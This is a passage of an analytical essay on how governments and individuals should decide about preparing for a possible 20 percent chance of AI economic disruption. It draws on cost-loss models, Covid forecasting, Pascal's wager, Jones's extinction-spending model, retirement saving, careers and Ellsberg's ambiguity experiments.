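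The calculation so far treats a loss of $80,000 as exactly twice as bad as a loss of $40,000. For someone who has only $100,000, the larger loss is much more than twice as bad. Suppose she minds every halving of her wealth equally and sees a 20 percent chance of losing $80,000. Her expected loss is $16,000, but she should be willing to pay up to about $27,500 for full protection. At that price, she should buy protection once the chance of loss reaches 20 percent, while someone who cared only about the average loss would wait for 34 percent. Richardson thinks most users of forecasts are probably averse to risk in this way. Stephenson finds a similar effect in a simulated month of frost warnings, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. A user who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8 percent of frost-free days, while one who wants to limit the damage in an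 unusually bad month should accept them on about 23 percent.

A council can rely on averages because it makes the same decision every winter night. AI will upend the economy once or not at all, but a government can still average across the many one-off dangers it faces. Suppose it faces 25 unrelated dangers, each with a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, and spends 5 on each to prevent half the loss. It would spend 125 and expect to lose 250, a total of 375, compared with an expected loss of 500 if it never prepared. Averaging works less well if one danger is much larger than the rest, but then there is more reason to be averse to risk, which lowers the probability needed to justify acting.

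### Covid as a failure to act

In April 2020, Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to the pandemic in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. Many American journalists had spent the first weeks of the outbreak telling readers to worry about flu instead of the coronavirus. Alexander blamed them for treating an unproven danger as one they could ignore, but not for failing to foresee the pandemic, because he thought hardly anyone could have.

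There is good evidence that the spread of the coronavirus was hard to predict. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters working with Philip Tetlock gave a 3 percent chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. According to the Winton Centre's *New blog*, they saw no reason to change that figure two weeks later. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) closed on 19 March with the answer "more than 200,000". Specialists did no better in a survey from 16 and 17 March, described by Tom Chivers in UnHerd, in which 18 experts on viruses and epidemics predicted the number of confirmed American cases by 29 March. Their average guess was 20,000, but the true figure was 122,653. Only three had allowed for a number that high in their worst case.

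*'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) presents the superforecasters' record more favorably. It reports that in early February the team expected between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by 20 March, and that the world reached 200,000 only one day before that date. Both accounts can be right, since forecasters can consider the range just below the true figure the most likely and still give too little chance to anything higher. Three percent was probably too low. When cases can double within days, a small error in estimating how fast an outbreak spreads leads to a large error in the predicted number of cases.

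A 3 percent chance of a pandemic would have justified some early measures but not others. *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (Harford, 2020) cites an official report from October 2019 that put the cost of a pandemic like that of 1918 at $3 trillion. If early measures could have prevented a tenth of that, they were worth up to $9 billion at a 3 percent chance and up to $60 billion at a 20 percent chance. $9 billion would pay for a lot of masks and tests, but not for closing a large country's schools and businesses. The difference between 3 and 20 percent therefore mattered, and Alexander's title is too lenient on the forecasters.

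In the forecasters' defence, they gave a 3 percent chance to a specific number of reported cases by a specific date. A pandemic that reached 200,000 cases in May would have been just as deadly and would have counted as a "no". Alexander doubted that anyone could honestly have put the chance of a disaster below 10 percent when Wuhan was already under lockdown. He thought a cost-benefit analysis using a 10 or 20 percent chance would have supported quarantine and social distancing.

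Harford's own case was more purely a failure to act, because better forecasting would not have helped him. In mid-February he interviewed an epidemiologist who thought the virus might infect more than half the world's population and kill a little under 1 percent of those infected. He worked out that this meant 50 million deaths and believed her, but he didn't buy masks or spaghetti. Chivers adds that people in public life also have a self-interested reason to do nothing, since an official or journalist who warns of dangers with a 10 percent chance will look foolish nine times out of ten, even if the odds are exactly right.

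### Treating "probably not" as "no"

Alexander thinks many people turn a probability into a yes or a no, with the dividing line at 50 percent. Shortly before the 2016 US election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning. Most people took that to mean he would lose, and were shocked when he won. In the cost-loss model, someone who acts only above 50 percent behaves as if every precaution cost half the loss it would prevent, but hardly any precaution is that expensive. Chivers compares this with Russian roulette, which people refuse to play despite an 83 percent chance of being fine.

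People can make the same mistake when they judge a remedy. American health officials advised the public against masks, and Alexander traces this to a medical habit of treating "not proven in good trials" as "doesn't work". He put the chance that masks helped at around 80 percent. The calculation should include the chance that a remedy works. If there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 50, a measure certain to prevent the loss is worth 10, and one with an 80 percent chance of preventing it is worth 8.

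Alexander's best-known illustration comes from cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them one day. He surveyed users of an internet forum devoted to probabilistic reasoning. Frequent users, many of whom had paid to be frozen, gave cryonics an average 12 percent chance of working. A comparison group with no interest in signing up gave it 15 percent. In Alexander's telling, the comparison group saw a number below 50 percent and concluded that cryonics wasn't worth buying, while the frequent users thought a 12 percent chance of eternal life was a bargain.

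However, *LessWrong and cryonics*, a reanalysis of several years of these surveys, quotes a reader who split the next year's frequent users by whether they had signed up. Those who had signed up gave cryonics a 26 percent chance of working on average, and the others gave it 12 percent. Across all respondents, people who thought it more likely to work were also somewhat keener on signing up. So the buyers were more optimistic after all, and they may also have been influenced by friends on the forum who had signed up. Alexander's point still partly holds, because even the buyers were paying for something they thought would probably fail.

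### Budgets, exaggeration and harm

A government that prepared for every danger with a 20 percent chance might run out of money. Harford writes that preparing Britain fully for a pandemic would have meant taking enormous sums from a health service already short of staff. Reserves are also hard to keep. In 2006, California announced a stockpile that was to include 50 million respirator masks and 2,400 portable ventilators. After a deep recession, the next governor cut its funding.

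When money is short, a measure must both pass its own threshold and offer a better return than the measures it would displace. Suppose the official has a fixed budget of 10 and can choose among three measures that cost 5 each. The expected saving is 20 from flood defences, 15 from a stockpile of masks and 10 from preparation for AI. All three are worth more than they cost, but she can afford only two, so she should buy the defences and the masks. To displace the masks, preparation for AI would need an expected saving above 15. Since it prevents a loss of 50, the chance of disruption would have to be above 30 percent. The limited budget therefore raises the threshold for preparing for AI from 10 percent to 30 percent.

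Only so many claims of this kind can be true. If 20 unrelated developments each had a 20 percent chance of transforming society in any 12-year period, about four of them would do so every 12 years, but the past 260 years contain only one Industrial Revolution. Most people who claim a one-in-five chance of something comparable must therefore be wrong, and anyone who claims it about AI should explain why AI is different. This is a reason to examine the 20 percent estimate more closely, but it doesn't change how to act if the estimate is right.

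Campaigners who would be caught exaggerating the odds may exaggerate the loss instead. A 2 percent chance of losing 1,000 has the same expected value as a 20 percent chance of losing 100, and few listeners could say whether 1,000 is reasonable. The official's best defence is to calculate how large the loss must be to justify acting. If the loss has a 20 percent chance of happening, a measure that costs 5 and would prevent half of it is worth taking when the loss would exceed 50. She can then ask whether the loss would be that large, which is easier than estimating its exact size.

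She should also insist on knowing how much harm the measure would prevent, because a frightening estimate of the total harm is irrelevant if nothing she does would reduce it. Opponents of a measure can exaggerate too, usually by inflating its cost, so she should check their figures in the same way.

Preparation can also make things worse. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease, but randomised trials later found that it increased the risk. Alexander accepts that experiences like this gave doctors good reason to demand trials, although he thinks they went too far in demanding them for masks. Similarly, a student might abandon a law degree because of a 20 percent chance that AI will take over legal work. If it never does, she will have given up a legal career unnecessarily.

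The harm can be counted as part of the cost. If the earlier programme, which costs 5 and is worth 10, has a 10 percent chance of backfiring and doing damage of 40, the expected damage is 4. The full cost is then 9, and the programme is still just worth having. If the chance of backfiring is 15 percent, the full cost is 11 and the official should drop it. People who say "better safe than sorry" often leave out the expected damage. Including it tends to favour measures such as better unemployment insurance, which can do only limited damage, over bans and emergency powers.

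### Pascal's wager

Multiplying odds by stakes leads to strange results when the stakes are unlimited. In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt that he exists. Believers give up some worldly pleasures, which is a finite loss, but if God exists, they gain infinite happiness. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so believing is the better bet whether the chance is one in two or one in a trillion.

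One problem is that the probability no longer affects the decision. The same argument would work for a god who rewards only atheists, if someone gave that god any chance of existing. Alexander's cryonics example comes close to this. If eternal life is infinitely valuable, a chance of one in a billion is as good a reason to sign up as his 12 percent.

Replacing infinity with very large numbers doesn't remove the difficulty. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with a probability 0.1 percent lower again. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup>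 of living 10<sup>50,000</sup> more years, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory about how to choose between risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, for any sure thing, a tiny chance of something good enough is better. Someone offered a series of trades, each for a slightly riskier ticket with a much larger prize, should therefore make them all. Under a timid theory, she should at some point refuse a slightly riskier ticket, however large its prize. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Anyone who maximises expected value without an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be has a reckless theory.

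The philosopher Bradley Monton avoids recklessness by ignoring any outcome whose probability is below some cut-off. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in a 1714 letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years can also be described as countless slightly different decades, each with a minute probability, and anyone who described it that way would have to ignore the whole prospect.

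They offer a repaired version, in which people ignore only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes. It is still timid, and they think every timid theory has a serious drawback. For example, a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version gives the winning ticket a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1 percent chance of saving 999, which is surely better. Each later version keeps those chances but saves ten times as many lives in the likely case and one fewer in the unlikely case. The 1,000th new version has a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Each version looks better than the one before, yet a timid theory can imply that the last is no better than the original raffle.

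Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, largely by pointing out the problems with rejecting it. One problem is that the ranking of two options can depend on events that neither could affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This can happen if value has an upper limit, because the good that people did long ago then affects how much more can be added. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse. But Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness has serious problems too. It also conflicts with plausible principles, and, as in Pascal's wager, it ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite one.

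A 20 percent chance of disruption falls outside this dispute. To justify a precaution against it, the loss prevented has to be only five times the cost. At one chance in a billion, the loss would have to be a billion times the cost, and the whole case would rest on that figure. No sensible cut-off for ignoring small probabilities would exclude one in five, or even the 3 percent the superforecasters gave in February 2020. People who reject Pascal's wager still insure their houses against fires much less likely than either. Francis makes a similar point about everyday life in *Summary*, a short guide to Beckstead and Thomas's paper. It would be silly to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shop, and just as silly to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

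### When one person's effort hardly matters

Whether a measure is justified depends on the chance that it will make a difference, which can be much lower than the 20 percent chance of disruption. If a worker saves $10,000 and then loses her job to AI, the money will almost certainly help her, so the chance that her saving matters is close to the chance that she loses the job. A government that reforms unemployment insurance is in a similar position. But someone who donates to research meant to stop AI from killing everyone will make a difference only if the danger is real, the research could prevent it, and this particular donation determines whether it does. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, asks whether people should make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of disaster "ever-so-slightly". Most individuals who try to prevent a global catastrophe face that question,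 even if the catastrophe itself is fairly likely.

Harris's *Summary*, a guide to Wilkinson's paper, describes a donor with £1,500 who could pay for mosquito nets and very probably save a life. Suppose that spending the same £1,500 on AI safety research would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100 billion. With eight billion people alive, that saves 0.08 lives on average, so the nets are clearly better. But if the donor also counts people who might live in the future, and there are more than about 100 billion of them, the research has the higher expected value, which keeps rising as she imagines more people. Her decision then rests on a tiny probability and a huge number that nobody can check, as in Pascal's wager.

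Ignoring small chances doesn't fully settle the matter for her. Suppose ten million donors each have £1,500 and ignore any chance below one in a million. None of them will give to the research. But if they hand their £15 billion to a foundation that follows the same rule, spending it all on research would lower the risk by one in 10,000, which the foundation can't ignore. The money and its effect are the same in both cases, so it seems wrong for the answer to depend on how many people decide how to spend it.

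## How much to prepare, for a country and for a person

The official can use the action threshold to judge whether a measure of a given size is worth its cost. But she can also choose the size. A government can spend a million dollars or a hundred billion on making AI safe, and a worker can save 5 percent of her pay or 50 percent. Both should increase the amount until the next dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of protection.

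### Jones's model of spending against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this rule to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so Jones asks how much we should spend to reduce the risk, without claiming that 4 percent was the right amount for Covid.

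US agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 percent chance of one person's death is worth $100,000. GDP per person is about $85,000, so removing a 1 percent chance that everyone dies would be worth more than a year's GDP.

In the model, a typical person divides her income y between consumption c and mitigation x, which means spending that lowers the risk of extinction, δ(x). If humanity survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which has value V, discounted by a factor β because it lies in the future. She chooses x to maximise

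u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

At the best choice, one more dollar does equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the satisfaction she would get from consuming the dollar. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Economists call this the first-order condition. If s is the share of income she spends on mitigation, Jones can rearrange it as

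s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. The average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

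The same calculation is easier to follow in dollars. Someone who spends 1.8 percent of $56,000 on mitigation spends about $1,000, so spending 1 percent more would cost her $10. That would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. At $10 million a life, this one-in-a-million reduction is also worth $10, so she should not spend any more than she already does.

The full model allows for diminishing returns, and it needs more inputs. Most of them are guesses:

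| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no mitigation | 1% | 0 to 2% | Guess, meant to be cautious |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | Guess |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% | Guess |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | Guess from the recent pace of AI |
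| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | US government practice |

With the baseline inputs, the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8 percent every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share is 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures give no weight to people not yet born. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best share averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs.

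In the other third, the best amount to spend was zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones estimates what the first dollar buys by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety. If spending were a fifth as effective, the first dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, and if the extinction risk were 0.1 percent, only 30 cents' worth. In both cases, the best amount to spend in the model is zero.

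### An apparent error in the model

The large percentages don't fit the model's inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That costs about $85,000 per person, but at $10 million a life, the reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. By these figures, the spending isn't worthwhile, yet spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost more than one and a half times as much.

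The cause appears to be a mix-up of units in the March 2025 draft. The model counts the effect of ten years of mitigation spending but the cost of only one. The rough calculation has the same problem. Its 1.8 percent is the best total to spend over all ten years, or 0.18 percent of GDP a year.

If the model counts the cost of all ten years, the best baseline share falls from 15.8 percent of GDP a year to zero, and most of the simulated runs also give zero. The best share would be 15.8 percent if the extinction risk over the decade were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and 8.3 percent if the risk were 5 percent. If the typical person gives weight to one future generation as large as today's population, the corrected baseline is about 5 percent.

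Safety spending could still be worthwhile. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and he may well be right. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that would cost around $2,900 per person, and it would be worth the money if it lowered the extinction risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. Spending 1 percent of GDP, about $310 billion a year, would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 points to be worthwhile.

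Nobody knows whether $100 billion a year would achieve that. In the baseline, it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points, but Jones chose the input behind that figure by imagining what a whole year's GDP could do. The first $100 billion could go to the most promising projects, so it might do far more per dollar. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a later model of how fast to develop AI, treats the productivity of safety research as its central unknown. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption in work like Jones's, that misaligned AI will harm people.

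Money may also be the wrong unit, since safety researchers need computing power that AI companies could use for other things. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that initially uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety. Moving some of the customers' share to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the services they receive over 18 months by 11.5 percent. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 25 percent, this lowers it to 14 percent, and if it would be 75 percent, to 51 percent. Gan acknowledges that these results also rest on judgements about the risk, but they suggest that a modest reduction in services could lower the risk a lot if safety research works roughly as the model assumes.

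### Spending against economic disruption

Jones's formula doesn't apply to economic disruption. If the official replaced Jones's 1 percent risk with her 20 percent chance of disruption, she would get 0.01 × 20% × 180, or 0.36, which corresponds to spending about 26 percent of GDP. The 180 is too high here because it represents the value of a whole life, or $10 million. A worker who loses $8,600 a year for ten years has lost less than 1 percent of that.

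She should use the loss that disruption would actually cause. Suppose it would cost the country 10 percent of GDP a year and preparation would prevent half of that. The country should then spend up to 0.2 × 10% × 0.5, or 1 percent of GDP a year, on preparation, if the spending and the loss last equally long. That is far less than the 26 percent from the wrong formula, but in the United States it is still about $310 billion a year.

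One percent of GDP is the most she should pay, because at that price the country only breaks even on average. Suppose the expected loss is 2 percent of GDP, and spending 0.2 percent would prevent a quarter of it, a benefit worth 0.5 percent of GDP. A second 0.2 percent would prevent a further 15 percent of the loss, worth 0.3 percent of GDP. A third would prevent another 5 percent, worth only 0.1 percent of GDP. She should stop after the second, at 0.4 percent of GDP, because the third costs more than it saves.

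A result from computer security leads to a similar answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 proof by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb that, under broad assumptions about diminishing returns, a company should spend at most about 37 percent of its expected loss from break-ins on preventing them. The best amount is often much less. If preparing for AI has similar returns, the official should spend at most 0.74 percent of GDP.

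The 10 percent loss is only an assumption. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the country as a whole gets richer, so the problem is how to compensate the workers who lose. Unemployment benefits transfer money from one person to another, so the official should count as costs only the scheme's administration and any work or investment that the taxes discourage. A scheme that pays out 3 percent of GDP might therefore cost the economy much less than 1 percent.

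### Accepting risk for faster growth

A country can also reduce the danger by slowing AI down, but it then gives up some growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the growth AI might bring. He supposes that AI would raise annual consumption growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, but that using it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

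The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as a person consumes more. At a risk aversion of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting at each level. The first row uses 1.01, which is almost the same as logarithmic utility.

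| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | Infinite consumption immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The acceptable risk falls from about a third to about 2 percent as risk aversion rises. The figures for infinite consumption are low because, at a risk aversion of 2, a year of life at today's American living standard scores 6 in the model and a year with unlimited wealth scores only 7. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, so getting there at once is worth only a small risk of losing everything.

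People don't tire of longer lives in the same way. If AI also halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 years to 200. Even very cautious people would then accept a risk of extinction of more than one in four. Jones points out that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would think extinction is much worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

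In a second version of the model, the risk builds up for as long as people use AI. With logarithmic utility and a risk of 1 percent a year, the best choice is to use it for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone had died by that point. At 2 percent a year, the best choice is never to start. Jones calls these annual risks "completely made up", and because the result is so sensitive to them, the model can settle little without a better estimate. If the median AI researcher's 5 percent can serve as an estimate of the one-time risk, it is almost exactly the cut-off for a risk aversion of 2.

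### Saving for retirement

Individuals face these choices too. In January 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, advised people not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away. He expects AI and robots to end scarcity, so he says saving "won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity within ten years. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade.

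HousingWire quotes Musk as saying that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true". A worker who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Musk or Soares is right needs to know how much less to save.

Suppose her career and her retirement will last equally long, she has logarithmic utility, and her savings earn no interest and are all she will have to live on. If she saves a share s of her pay, and q is the chance that her savings will matter, she should maximise

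ln(1 − s) + q × ln(s).

The best share of her pay to save is q ÷ (1 + q), where q is the chance that her savings will matter. If they are certain to matter, she should save 50 percent, which divides her money evenly between work and retirement. If there is a 20 percent chance that they will be useless, whether because everything is free or because everyone is dead, q is 0.8 and she should save 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44 percent.

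Her saving falls so little because the less she saves, the poorer she will be if she does need the money. If she shared Soares's doubts and put the chance that her savings will be useless at 50 percent, she should still save 33 percent, and at 80 percent she should save 17 percent. A commenter on Annapurna's *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026) similarly wrote that someone who sees an 80 percent chance of being dead in two years "still need[s] a plan for the other 20%".

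People who already have savings can sensibly stop adding to them at a lower probability that savings will be useless. In the same model, a worker who starts with half a career's pay in the bank should add nothing more once that probability reaches 50 percent. Soares has a retirement account from an earlier job at Google, so his decision may be less extreme than it sounds. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* points out that most people, unlike Musk, can't afford to be wrong about abundance. Their retirement savings are often all that protects them from hardship in old age.

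### When the job is at risk too

AI could also take away a worker's income while her bills stay the same, which is a reason to save more. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year and would normally earn the same for the second half of her career. Leaving retirement aside, she has no reason to move money from one half to the other. But suppose there is a 20 percent chance that she loses her job to AI and earns only $20,000 a year in the second half. With logarithmic utility and no interest, she should save about $7,600 a year in the first half, or 13 percent of her pay.

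Suppose she has both worries at once, with a 20 percent chance that she loses her job, a 20 percent chance that money stops mattering, and a 60 percent chance that nothing changes. She should still save about $3,800 a year. The chance of losing her job affects that amount more than the equal chance of abundance does, because an extra dollar would help her most when she has only $20,000.

This depends on how far her pay would fall. If she could find other work at $40,000, she should save nothing for the second half, because the chance that money stops mattering would outweigh the risk of a pay cut. The turning point is $30,000, half her current pay. A radiologist with few other ways to earn a similar income therefore has more reason to save than a young office worker who could retrain as an electrician, even if both think disruption from AI is equally likely.

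Musk's critics have mostly argued that the gains from AI may not reach ordinary households. When he renewed his claim in the autumn of 2026, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) reported that seven financial and technology experts advised workers to keep planning for retirement. Varghese, in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, imagines a household in the United Arab Emirates whose monthly bills fall by 100 dirhams thanks to AI, while its pay falls by 400 because there are fewer shifts. The household is 300 dirhams a month worse off even though AI has made some things cheaper, as Musk predicted. Rents may not fall even if robots put up the buildings, because robots can't create more land near a good school.

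Varghese also asks who would pay the "universal high income" that Musk has proposed. Someone who works in one country and retires to another can't yet know which government would pay it, how much it would be or when it would start. Varghese thinks saving less would make sense if the cost of housing or care fell and stayed down, or if a dependable new income appeared. But a worker has to decide how much to save while she is still earning, before she knows whether any of this will happen. If she guesses wrong, she may have few years left to make up the shortfall.

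### Hedges that work either way

A hedge pays off when other things go badly. For a worker who fears AI, the most obvious hedge is a fund that owns shares in a wide range of companies. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the total income of capital owners ends up about 80 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Some of that gain goes to people who invest later, but existing shareholders should get a good part of it. The fund would therefore tend to do well in the years when she might lose her job. If AI disappoints, she probably still has her job, and the fund is an ordinary retirement investment.

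Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, takes this approach. She expects AI to make Americans richer and has bet on it through an index fund, but she rejects Musk's advice to stop saving. The index fund is an imperfect hedge. Varghese notes that if companies all use the same AI tools and compete on price, customers may get most of the gains and shareholders little. A fund that holds only AI companies would be a stronger hedge for an accountant but a poor one for a programmer at an AI company, who could lose her job and her savings in the same crash.

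Some of the money should also be easy to reach. Savers usually can't draw on a pension before a certain age without a penalty, so a pension is little help to someone who loses her job at 45. A reserve that covers several months of bills would help her whether she lost the job to AI or to an ordinary recession. So would a smaller mortgage, because it lowers the income she needs. She can take both steps without deciding whether Musk, Soares or the median economist is right.

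### Careers and skills

Choosing a career under a 20 percent chance of disruption is another tradeoff between average income and safety. Suppose a student can enter a profession that pays $80,000 a year, or $30,000 if AI disrupts it, or take up a trade that pays $65,000 either way. At 20 percent, the profession pays $70,000 on average, so someone who cared only about average income would choose it unless the chance of disruption rose above 30 percent. With logarithmic utility, she should switch to the trade at about 21 percent. At 20 percent, the two options are then almost equally good for her, and she can reasonably let her interests decide.

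Skills are easier to change than careers, and advice about skills is common. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously*, an essay from early 2026, first argues that people should act early because preparation makes them better at their jobs even if it turns out to be unneeded. It then concedes that this reasoning "can justify almost anything", and proposes testing whether a step would be worth taking even if nothing transformative happened for fifteen years.

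The test is useful but too strict. Suppose a course costs $3,000 and would save a worker $30,000 in lost earnings if AI disrupts her job, but is otherwise useless. The course fails the test, yet at a 20 percent chance of disruption its expected savings are $6,000, twice its price. The test makes most sense for large commitments, such as leaving a profession, where a mistaken forecast would be expensive. For a cheap course, she can simply compare the price with the expected savings.

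More specifically, the essay advises people to concentrate on work whose quality is hard to check. AI has improved fastest where a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones, as in mathematics and programming. The essay therefore predicts that AI will take over routine analysis and standard drafts before it takes over decisions about which problem to solve. It also warns that people who hand their work to AI can lose the skill to do it themselves. For example, endoscopists who had routinely used AI did measurably worse when they had to work without it.

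Even judgement may offer less protection than this suggests. Furman (2026) began his career as a junior economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, he says he told a reporter that if he were running the council and had to choose between 20 staff with current or future doctorates and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Many friends and former colleagues objected. Furman says he may be wrong, but he worries about people who learn by doing the kind of work that AI can now do.

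His worry points to a problem with the advice to move towards judgement, because people usually acquire judgement by doing routine work first. The essay cites a 2025 working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that found a relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. A senior economist can spend more time on hard questions straight away, but a new graduate may first have to find an employer willing to train her, and she has good reason to accept somewhat lower pay in return for the training.

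Savings and skills also can't replace everything people get from a job. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, uses studies of retirees to consider what happens to people who lose their work but have enough money, and urges employers and AI companies to start planning for it. Musk has a similar concern about the future he predicts. The Miami Herald quotes him asking whether people would really want a world where they could have everything but their jobs no longer mattered.

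## Deciding when the probability itself is in doubt

The official needs a probability to calculate what preparation is worth. Suppose she can't settle on one, because her advisers and the published surveys give figures between 2 and 40 percent and she has no good reason to rule any of them out. Some decision theorists would tell her to use an average. Others think averaging would discard information that ought to affect her decision.

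### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because he doesn't know where the ball will land but can calculate the odds. Someone who starts a new kind of business faces uncertainty, because she can list what might happen but can't calculate how likely each outcome is.

Many problems fall between the two. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) suggests a middle level at which the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure, which is roughly the official's position. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the most advanced AI is harder to assess than anything Knight described. Someone testing a new drug for liver damage knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, some of the worst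 harms may be ones nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group of people write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

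Economists call uncertainty about the probability itself "ambiguity", as distinct from uncertainty about an outcome whose probability is known. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat the two differently. In his example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Most people choose the urn with the known mix when drawing a red ball wins $100, and they choose it again when the prize is for drawing a black ball.

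No single set of credences can explain both choices. A person who prefers the known urn for red must think red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn. If she also prefers the known urn for black, she must put black below 50 percent too. But every ball is red or black, so her two credences should add up to 100 percent.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most people switch and prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Adding the same winning colour to both bets shouldn't change which is better. Both popular bets have known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Some people stick to their choices even after seeing the conflict.

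### One credence or a range

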